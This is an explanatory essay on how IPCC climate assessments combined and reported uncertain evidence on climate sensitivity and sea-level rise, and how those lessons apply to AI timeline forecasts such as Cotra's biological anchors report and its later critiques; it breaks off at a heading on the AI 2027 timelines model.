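AR5's projections of warming this century started from the 5th to 95th percentile of the CMIP5 results. If the models had been a random sample of all plausible models, that range would have had a 90% chance of containing the actual warming. AR5 called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors the models share, as AR6 later did for past warming. If the true distribution is bell-shaped and the range holds exactly 66% of it, a 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide.

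The size of the discount is a matter of judgement, and the discount does not indicate whether the models are more likely to be too hot or too cold. It also starts from the models' own range, so it works badly if the models as a group become inconsistent with the other evidence.

The CMIP6 models had sensitivities from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of them were above 5°C, and 27% were above the most sensitive CMIP5 model. Studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too. Treating every model as equally credible would have raised the top of the sensitivity range just as other evidence pointed to a narrower range.

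Sherwood and colleagues drew on three lines of evidence. The first was how clouds and other processes respond to warming, based on present-day observations and detailed process models. The second was the warming since the nineteenth century. The third was the climate of the distant past, mainly the most recent ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about three million years ago. They used global climate models to interpret this evidence, for example to work out what the historical record would look like if sensitivity were high, but did not reach their estimate by tallying the models' own sensitivities.

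Cold periods pointed to a sensitivity of about 2.5°C and warm ones to about 3.2°C. A value below 2°C was hard to square with any of the three lines, while the strongest evidence against a value above 4.5°C came from the ice age. AR6 followed this approach, and its range is much narrower than the spread of the models:

| | Range | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
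| AR5, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely (at least 66%) |
| CMIP6 models | 1.8–5.6°C | Full spread |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% |
| | 2.3–4.7°C | 90% |
| AR6, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | Likely (at least 66%) |
| | 2–5°C | Very likely (at least 90%) |

In its final wording, the IPCC graded the two ends of the "very likely" range separately, with high confidence in the 2°C end and medium confidence in the 5°C end. The separate grades show that the case against very high sensitivity is weaker than the case against very low sensitivity, which a single grade would have hidden. The IPCC also published what each line of evidence implied by itself. The instrumental record and past climates supplied only one-sided limits. More recently, *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of observation,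 the balance between ice and liquid in clouds.

### Why independent evidence narrows a range

For each possible climate sensitivity, Sherwood and colleagues worked out how well it would explain each line of evidence, then multiplied the results instead of averaging the lines into a mixture. Multiplication suits separate measurements of the same quantity because, unlike rival accounts, they can all be right at once.

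Suppose three bell-shaped estimates of sensitivity all centre on 3°C, each with a standard deviation of 1°C. A mixture of the three still has a standard deviation of 1°C. If their errors are independent, multiplying the estimates reduces the standard deviation to 1/√3, or about 0.58°C, because all three are unlikely to miss in the same direction by the same amount.

Shared errors remove most of the benefit of combining estimates. If n equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, the combined variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one. At a correlation of 0.8, combining three estimates that each have a standard deviation of 1°C reduces it only to 0.93°C. A scientist who wrongly treated the errors as independent would calculate 0.58°C and publish a range less than two thirds of the proper width.

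Multiplying estimates can also hide a conflict between them. If the three estimates were centred on 2°C, 3°C and 4°C, the product would have the same standard deviation as before, 0.58°C, while the mixture's would rise to 1.29°C. The method is safe only after checking that the lines of evidence are broadly consistent and that none has too narrow a range. Sherwood and colleagues therefore tried dropping lines of evidence and changing their starting assumptions, and the 66% range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, likewise warn that simple rules for combining unlike sources easily mislead.

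The lines of evidence were not wholly independent. Modellers know how much the world warmed in the twentieth century, and some may have set the strength of aerosol cooling in their models to match it, or abandoned a model whose sensitivity looked wrong. An error in interpreting the historical record could then bias the evidence from models in the same direction. Sherwood and colleagues call this a "reinforcing" dependence. To limit it, they relied on observations and on process models that play no part in climate simulations, and used estimates of aerosol effects that do not depend on past temperature trends.

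A burst of warming 56 million years ago also supported the team's conclusions. Scientists reconstruct its temperature and carbon dioxide in much the same way as they do for the warm period three million years ago, so the team assumed that the errors in the two reconstructions were 80% correlated. Under that assumption, adding the older event narrowed the result only slightly. The team left it out, partly for that reason and partly because the world was so different then.

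The same check would apply to AI timelines. A survey of experts and a trend extrapolation might both point to 2032, but if the experts had studied the trend before answering, the survey would add less evidence than it seems to.

### The dispute over "hot models"

AR6 also had to correct its projections of future warming. It combined a simplified model, tuned to the assessed sensitivity, with three studies that weighted models by how well they matched past temperatures. For 2100, the corrected projections were between 0.2°C and 0.7°C below the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario. This method produced only global figures, so researchers studying rainfall in one region, or daily extremes, still had to use the models themselves, and many kept averaging all of them.

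In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues argued that giving every climate model equal weight, or "model democracy," exaggerates the likely effects of climate change. In Carbon Brief, they explain their proposal to screen models by transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year. Keeping only the models between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, AR6's "likely" range, closely reproduces the corrected global projections. This excludes 40% of the ensemble, while screening by equilibrium sensitivity would exclude 60%. They would keep the hot models for studies of unlikely but severe outcomes, since they put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%.

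Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein, Cael and colleagues (2022) objected in the same journal that August, in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) later provided fuller evidence in *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity*, which found no universal relationship between a model's sensitivity and the regional changes it projects. They examined the conditions behind floods, droughts and wildfires in regions including the Amazon, Australia and East Asia. The models generally projected more droughts, but the size of the increase did not correlate statistically significantly with sensitivity. In the Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models*, Jeremy Walton, one of the researchers, calls using high-sensitivity models for regional projections "just as valid" as using the others.

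The two sides partly agree. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that drought risk in the North American southwest has little to do with sensitivity, and that screening discards useful information. Swaminathan's results do not make the hot models' global temperatures any more credible. They disagree about whether a model that does badly on one quantity should lose influence over another. There is a case for this with global warming, because Lehner and colleagues report that models' warming trends from 1981 to 2014 have a correlation of 0.79 with their trends to 2100 in CMIP6, though only 0.53 in CMIP5. There seems to be little or no case for it with drought, so one set of weights cannot serve every question.

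There is also no settled rule for how much weight a poorly performing model should lose. Under the formula that Hawkins and Sutton used, a model that simulated twice the observed past warming still gets half the weight of a perfect one, whereas a screen could exclude it. Lehner and colleagues list the strength of the weighting and the treatment of related models as open problems. Screening could affect future models too, because developers have a reason to steer towards the accepted range if impact studies ignore models outside it. Later agreement among models would then be weaker evidence.

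Hausfather and colleagues also offer a way to keep every model, which is to compare them at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, rather than in the same year. A hot model reaches 2°C sooner, but it can still be informative about what a 2°C world is like. When Lehner and colleagues compared global rainfall this way, the extra disagreement in CMIP6 almost disappeared, which means it had come from how fast the models warm and not from how rainfall responds to warming.

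The comparison is imperfect because the speed of warming can affect some results. Policymakers also still need a separate forecast of when 2°C will arrive. But models that disagree about the date can still agree on what follows from it. An AI forecaster could likewise check whether models with early and late dates for the Automated Coder imply the same consequences.

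## Sea-level rise: reporting ice-sheet processes on which models disagree

Assessors narrowed the estimated range for climate sensitivity by combining several lines of evidence. They have less usable evidence on the Antarctic ice sheet, because models either omit the process that may matter most for future sea level or represent it in ways that experts dispute. AI forecasters are in a similar position when they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development.

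The main concern is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, most of which rests on bedrock below sea level. Its rapid disintegration could raise the oceans by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013, *Climate change prediction*). Nobody knows how much of that rise could happen by 2100. Bakker, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Sea-level projections representing the deeply uncertain contribution*, found that this unknown can outweigh the other uncertainties in a projection.

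### Why AR4 left out faster ice flow

In its first three assessments, the IPCC judged a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise this century improbable, and in the third, in 2001, it called this "very unlikely". But in the decade before AR4 (2007), scientists observed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than ice-sheet models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, while many others began to reconsider the ice sheet's future.

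AR4 calculated how much seawater would expand as it warmed, how much mountain glaciers would melt, and how snowfall and melting would change the surface of the ice sheets. But as the IPCC acknowledged at the time, no models yet covered key processes that could make the ice flow into the sea much faster. For its summary table, AR4 assumed that the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate.

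The table gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.38 metres by the 2090s under the lowest emission scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 metres under the highest. On RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, Stefan Rahmstorf broke down the central estimate for the highest scenario. Expansion of seawater added 28 cm and glaciers added 12 cm. Surface changes on the ice sheets subtracted 3 cm and the extra ice flow added 3 cm, so the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets together made no net contribution to the 40 cm total.

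The full chapter of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) tested two other assumptions about the extra flow. The rise would be 2 cm smaller if the extra flow gradually died away, and the upper ends of the ranges would be 10 to 20 cm higher if it grew in proportion to global warming. The chapter said it could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was, so it gave the 5th to 95th percentile range of the model results without saying how likely the actual rise was to fall inside it. The table's heading noted that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text added that larger values were possible.

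Brysse and colleagues list three alternatives the assessment authors had: using the unreliable ice-flow models with a warning, presenting several rough estimates side by side, or calling the published total a probable lower bound. The assessment authors considered the rough estimates but did not use them, partly because that research was new and had not yet passed peer review.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to study the decision. They accept that the new observations were the main cause, but also find that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty seem greater. Other AR4 teams published projections despite limited consensus. The climate sensitivity team showed a wide spread of conflicting estimates, and the working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term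 contribution, with a confidence level. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the sea-level team could likewise have published the range of possible numbers and said plainly that experts disagreed about them.

Brysse and colleagues, who include all three of those researchers, see the decision as an example of "erring on the side of least drama", a tendency among scientists to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Several AR4 authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues concede that this may be true, and a single decision cannot show whether caution or the state of the evidence led to it.

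### How people read the range

AR4's table gave a maximum of 59 cm, down from 88 cm in 2001, and many articles reported this cut as good news. The two figures were calculated differently. The 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, was for 2100 instead of the 2090s, and came from a 95% range instead of a 90% one. Rahmstorf explained that, on a like-for-like basis, the expected rise had hardly changed, while the ice sheets had come to look less predictable. The published maximum fell because the IPCC had left much of the uncertainty about ice out of the number and discussed it in the text.

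It was also hard to tell what the range covered, because it included some extra ice flow but no further acceleration. The German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, proposed removing the ice-flow estimate from the table and discussing it only in the text, but the proposal got no support. The authors rejected it partly because they could not recalculate the ranges quickly.

In September 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that the pursuit of consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. In a 2008 letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, AR4 authors called parts of this argument misleading and pointed to the written qualifications in the summary. Oppenheimer and colleagues replied that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications, and that people frequently cited 59 cm without them. Three of these critics had also been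 AR4 authors.

Some users did pass the warning on. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Future Sea Level Changes* explained the assumption about ice flow behind the range, and gave 48 to 79 cm as the upper range if the flow increased with temperature. A British assessment in 2009 developed a separate high-end scenario and compared it with AR4's figures plus the extra ice flow. Both used the 10 to 20 cm that AR4 had given as an illustration, which suggests that users are more likely to repeat a caveat if it includes a number.

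In 2013, AR5 gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise and noted in the same table that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push sea level substantially above it. It stated with medium confidence that the additional rise would not exceed several tenths of a metre this century.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) examined five regional assessments that relied on AR5's numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four took the "likely" range to have a 90% probability, and one took it to have 66 to 100%. None of the five understood that AR5's sea-level authors had meant about 66%. Four assessments made some attempt to consider extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave AR5's warning as the reason.

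The confusion over the range is understandable, because only a footnote to the summary table explained that AR5 had downgraded the models' 90% range to "likely". Church, Clark and colleagues, who wrote the AR5 chapter, also had to correct journalists and bloggers who mistook the top of the "likely" range for a worst case.

### AR6's two sets of projections

AR6 contains two sets of sea-level projections, which differ in the ice-sheet processes they include. The projections for a given emission scenario began as several probability distributions for the rise, each using a different method for the ice sheets.

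Two of the methods drew on large comparisons of ice-sheet models. The authors judged agreement between these two methods to be medium and gave the combined result medium confidence. A third method used a single Antarctic model that includes marine ice-cliff instability. A fourth used structured expert judgement, in which researchers ask specialists for probability ranges and combine the answers by a formal procedure. The low-confidence set combines all four methods.

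Marine ice-cliff instability is a hypothesis about what happens after an ice shelf breaks up. Ice shelves float on the sea and hold back the glaciers behind them. Meltwater can fill the cracks in a shelf and force them open until the shelf disintegrates, which may leave a cliff of ice at the water's edge. If the cliff is tall enough, it may collapse under its own weight and expose another. The bed under much of West Antarctica slopes down towards the interior, so each new cliff could be taller than the last and the retreat could sustain itself.

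The authors combined the methods using a probability box, which encloses several cumulative probability curves without averaging them. At each percentile, the box extends from the lowest value that any method gives to the highest. If one method puts the 83rd percentile at 0.9 metres and another puts it at 1 metre, the box covers 0.9 to 1 metre there. The box is wider at percentiles where the methods disagree more.

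AR6's main ranges run from the lowest 17th percentile in the box to the highest 83rd percentile. Every method in the box therefore gives at least a 66% chance that the rise will fall inside the range. These are the figures for 2100, measured from the average for 1995–2014:

| Emissions | Medium-confidence set | Low-confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.32–0.79 m |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

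With very high emissions, the two extra methods raise the top of the range by 59 cm but leave the bottom unchanged. With low emissions, they raise the top by only 17 cm. For 2050, the medium-confidence ranges in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) are 15 to 23 cm under the lowest scenario and 20 to 29 cm under the highest. Disagreement about the ice sheets therefore matters much more to a planner preparing for 2100 than to one preparing for 2050, and more still if emissions stay high.

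A probability box gives limits on a probability instead of a single figure. Under very high emissions, none of the four methods gives more than a 17% chance of a rise above 1.60 metres, and some may give far less. Both medium-confidence methods give at most a 17% chance of a rise above 1.01 metres, but at least one of the other two gives more than 17%. Combining the four into a single distribution would hide this difference.

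Like AR6's range for past warming, the probability box needs no weights. But for sea level, AR6 did not lower the stated probability to allow for shared errors. It called only the medium-confidence range "likely" and attached no likelihood phrase to the wider one.

The authors judged that evidence on ice-cliff instability was limited and agreement was low. Under the IPCC's guidance, such a finding would get no confidence level, but they assigned one anyway. The process could add half a metre to sea-level rise, which is surely important enough to report.

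### The storyline of a two-metre rise

AR6 also describes a storyline in which sea level rises much more because Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than projected, instabilities spread abruptly around the continent, and Greenland loses ice faster. Under high emissions, these processes together could add more than a metre by 2100. Its summary for policymakers states that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out under very high emissions.

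A storyline describes a physically plausible chain of events and does not need a probability. Planners can learn from it what to watch for, such as the early loss of ice shelves, which they cannot learn from the top end of a range. The IPCC's label for it, "low-likelihood, high-impact", is less helpful. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), by Robert Lempert and colleagues, explains that the label covers both outcomes that assessors consider improbable and outcomes whose probability is not well known. The IPCC authors declined to give odds for the ice sheets, but someone who sees "low-likelihood" may assume that they worked out the odds and found them small.

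Later research has weakened part of the case for the most extreme projections. Under the highest warming scenario, most ice-sheet models still project that Antarctica will add only a few tens of centimetres to sea level by 2200, but one model with ice-cliff instability projects 5 metres. That model also assumes a large ocean warming, so ice-cliff instability may not account for the whole difference. Its design was partly motivated by the possibility that Antarctica lost a great deal of ice in the last interglacial, a warm period about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* presents evidence that one of the continent's largest ice shelves lasted through that period. This evidence makes such a drastic response to warming look less plausible, though it does not directly test whether tall cliffs collapse.

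*From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* reports results from two ice-sheet models run with many parameter values and checked against observations. It gives probabilities for the centuries after 2100, for which AR6 reported only low confidence. It finds that very strong warming early in this millennium makes the eventual collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet "virtually certain", but the timing of the ice loss remains uncertain. Two models cover few of the possible model structures, so the probabilities may still be too precise.

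New evidence of this kind may not change a probability box much. Rejecting the ice-cliff model completely would shrink the low-confidence range only if that model had set the range's upper edge. If the expert judgements had set it, the range would stay the same until someone repeated the survey. A weighted mixture has an advantage over the box because it would respond to any loss of confidence in one of its models.

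### What planners do with the figures

Coastal planners usually reduce a full set of projections to a few sea levels for building codes and infrastructure plans, and the confidence grade can easily get lost. Kopp and colleagues compare how several American states and cities dealt with this before AR6.

California's 2017 assessment put sea-level projections with probabilities in the same table as an extreme scenario with no probability. The state's 2018 guidance boxed particular columns of the table. It recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion, and the extreme scenario, based on a global rise of 2.5 metres by 2100, for decisions with extremely high risk aversion. The guidance was simple to apply, but its choice of columns was a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a scientific finding.

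Maryland's report gives the higher-confidence projections in its main table and describes those with ice-cliff instability in the text below. An early draft had put both in tables, but the team worried that readers would not see the difference in confidence. New Jersey's experts used probability boxes in 2019 but did not draw them. Their table gave the lower end of the likely range a greater than 83% chance of being exceeded and the upper end a less than 17% chance. The low figures came from one set of projections and the high ones from a study of expert judgement.

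In 2022 a US federal task force used AR6 to lower the maximum in the government's scenarios for global sea-level rise this century to 2 metres, from 2.5 metres in the 2017 scenarios. The scenarios are meant for testing how coastal plans would perform over a wide range of futures, so the maximum does not need a precise probability.

The low-confidence set also covers only low and very high emissions, because there was too little research for AR6 to include the intermediate emissions that current policies lead to. A planner who expects intermediate emissions can use either a "likely" range that leaves out the disputed processes or a wider one that assumes too much or too little warming.

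AR6 also presents its projections as the range of dates by which sea level might reach a given height. This suits planners who know that a sea wall will fail after, say, a one-metre rise and need to know how long they have to replace it. AI timelines take the same form, and an AI forecaster could draw a similar box around rival curves.

### Alarm or neglect

Publishing a low-confidence figure is risky because journalists may report 2 metres as the forecast, or planners may see "low confidence" and ignore the figure.

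Brysse and colleagues describe how a false alarm affected NASA. In February 1992, after measuring high levels of ozone-destroying chemicals, its scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Arctic ozone did fall to record lows in the winter of 2010–2011. A reasonable warning can still damage the credibility of the people who give it, particularly if the public hears a possibility as a prediction.

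With sea level, though, most of the documented mistakes are in the opposite direction. Readers took AR4's 59 cm for a maximum and the top of AR5's "likely" range for a worst case, and four regional assessments treated that range as more certain than the IPCC intended. These errors all made a large rise look less probable than the scientists thought it was, so leaving the disputed processes out of the numbers did not keep the message neutral.

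Kopp and colleagues argue that assessors should put both kinds of uncertainty into the main figures and tables, because those are what other people copy. Many of these researchers worked on AR6's sea-level chapter, so they are defending their own design. Most of their examples predate the chapter, and these show that caveats in the text fail, but not that AR6's two sets of projections work better.

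The IPCC's 2019 special report on the oceans also advised planners on which figures to use. People planning something they can easily adapt later often prefer the "likely" range. Those deciding on critical infrastructure also consider rises above that range (more than 1.1 metres by 2100 under very high emissions) and estimates from lower-confidence methods such as expert judgement. On this advice, a low-confidence figure is a reason to check whether a power station would survive the rise, even if nobody can say how likely the rise is.

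## Biological anchors: a 2020 forecast built from weighted hypotheses

The IPCC's sea-level authors avoided weighting rival ice-sheet methods by drawing a box around them. A year earlier, Ajeya Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), had taken the opposite approach and become the first influential AI timeline to give rival hypotheses explicit weights. Transformative AI (TAI) means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funded AI safety research. The foundation had asked for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

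### Six estimates of one quantity

Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much computation it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

For four of the six hypotheses, or "anchors", Cotra used one formula:

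training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of adjustable values in the neural network, and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples the network needs. With α at about 0.8, a network twice as large needs about 1.7 times as many examples.

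H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be about a second for writing grammatical sentences, but could be much longer for learning a new skill over several months. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

These are the anchors and their weights, with central estimates from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

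| Anchor | Assumption | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with P equal to the bytes in the human genome and a long H | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
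| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ operations a second per animal, assuming the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm.

Cotra set the weights partly by starting with the anchor that required the most compute and working down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She then divided the 80% among the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute. Cotra wrote that this division depended on intuitions that could differ from person to person, and that she could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third.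 That change alone might keep the combined curve from reaching 50% this century.

Some evidence did affect the weights. AlphaStar, a game-playing AI, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of roughly $1 million. If about that much compute were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already. Ruling out such low amounts removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. Cotra took this into account when weighting the two anchors.

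To turn FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and hardware prices would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Cotra arrived at a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. In the "none of these" case, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century.

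Cotra also published an aggressive forecast with a median of 2040 and a conservative one with a median of 2090. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, treats these as roughly a 90% range for the median. A range of 2040 to 2090 is a much weaker claim than "2050", the date most people remembered.

### Which uncertainty the mixture captured

Cotra's mixture captured uncertainty about one quantity, the computation needed to train TAI with 2020 methods. The central estimates of its hypotheses differ by a factor of up to ten trillion.

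Four of the six anchors use the same formula, so they disagree about parameter values rather than structure. The three horizon anchors, which hold 65% of the weight, differ only in the value of H. In climate terms, they resemble a perturbed-parameter ensemble more than a multi-model one. The genome anchor changes P. Only the lifetime and evolution anchors replace the formula, and together they hold 15% of the weight.

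All six anchors assume that enough training computation yields the capability, given suitable data and training environments. They also use the same projections for hardware prices and spending, and largely the same projection for algorithms. An error in any of these moves every anchor's date in the same direction, so reweighting the anchors doesn't fix it.

The 10% for "none of these" covers the possibility that TAI needs even more computation than the evolution anchor implies. Cotra gave no separate weight to the opposite possibility, that a new method needs far less than any anchor implies, but she did discuss it. According to Epoch AI, she thought the curve was probably too high for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

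An early reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the work, compared the framework to a climate model in a comment and objected to averaging its dates with those from other methods. The reader argued that forecasters should change the model's inputs instead, and that even someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could do so. But someone who thinks the amount of training is the wrong thing to measure has no obvious change to make, except putting more weight on "none of these".

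### A forecast or a bound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He doubted that the anchors were informative, and he expected a change of methods too large to represent as a rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander compares this to the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Since many researchers were looking for new methods, Yudkowsky expected them to find one well before the 2050s. He also warned that a long report full of alternative calculations would lend the approach authority despite any caveats.

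Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had misread Cotra's report as assuming that TAI would come from the machine-learning methods of 2020. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful. He reasoned that if brute-force training would work by some date, TAI should arrive by then or sooner, because a cleverer method could only bring it forward.

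This answers the objection about new methods well, but it is less convincing to anyone who doubts that brute force would work at all, since the bound depends on that. It also changes how to score the forecast. Arrival in 2031 would be consistent with an upper bound of 2052 but would fall at the 10th percentile of Cotra's curve. People are likely to read a curve with a labelled median as a forecast, much as they read AR4's 59 cm as a maximum.

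Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, chiefly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist added in passing that Cotra's projection for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

### Where the dates went wrong

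Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to account for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that the central estimates of compute-based models were in the 2030s by early 2026.

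Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examines the source of the error, using John Crox's comparison of the older projections with data from Epoch AI. The largest miss was in algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, but it grew about 3-fold. Cotra was fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but left out the increasing length of training runs. Effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year.

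Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold a year, which looks too high for Cotra. The trends she projected for after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4-fold. A rough calculation supports the lower figure and shows how much each input mattered. It starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and applies constant growth until effective compute reaches each anchor's central estimate:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
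|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4x (Cotra's trends) | 2043 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 4.7x (computation corrected) | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 5.6x (algorithms corrected) | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 10.7x (both corrected) | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |

The calculation ignores the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025, so it probably exaggerates the error in computation. It also ignores her limits on spending and hardware improvement. Even so, replacing her growth rates moves each date by 14 to 22 years. Switching from the short to the long horizon moves the date by 13 years at her growth rates and 5 at the actual ones. Cotra spread her uncertainty over the anchors but used single values for trends that turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in 2022 that this would make the model overconfident.

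Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same median date, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck.

### A wrong number or a wrong model?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model mostly held up. AI improved through larger training runs, and no new paradigm replaced deep learning. The main surprise came around 2024, when developers found that models could do longer tasks if they computed for longer before answering. Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training. Alexander thinks the change in 2024 was too small to explain the forecast's error. He adds that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, though a new paradigm was not the reason.

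On this account, the forecast failed because of its parameters, and correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have nearly fixed it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because TAI has not arrived and Alexander had to measure the error against newer forecasts. Many of these share Cotra's central assumption, so if it is wrong, they are wrong too, and comparing them with hers won't reveal the mistake. TAI is also a more demanding milestone than the versions of AGI that many current forecasts use.

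Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth in effective compute explains only part of that shift, moving the model's central scenario from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from Crox's much lower estimate of the computation required, which also differed between Cotra's anchors.

Even the error in forecasting algorithmic progress was partly structural. Cotra's main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow task but not for TAI. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and most of the gap comes from applying evidence about one task to another. Later research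 found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, so using a single rate for all of them was a doubtful assumption about the model's form.

"Algorithmic progress" is also a broad category. Epoch AI attributes the yearly threefold fall in development costs to better data as well as new training techniques. With a category this broad, forecasters can account for many surprises by raising the growth rate, which makes the model's structure seem more reliable than it may be. Epoch AI later replaced the biological estimates with a bound based on how neural networks improve with scale, but kept the projections of investment, hardware and algorithms. This change tests the anchors against another method, but not the assumption they share.

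David Schneider-Joseph raised a structural problem that Alexander and perhaps many others had missed. Alexander explains in *Open Thread 422* that Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI algorithms were than the brain partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. The comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, yet she used the answer as a measurement of algorithms in 2020 and added progress from that year onward. At Cotra's rate of progress, 1.3x a year, moving the starting point by 20 years changes the computation needed by a factor of about 190. At the corrected rate of 3x, the factor is about 3.5 billion.

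## The AI Futures Model: three methods combined into one forecast

Cotra used brains, genomes and evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates from measurements of existing AI systems. Since April 2025 it has published a series of forecasts and explained each change, so readers can see how much the forecasts changed because of new data and how much because the model was rebuilt.

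### The AI 2027 timelines model

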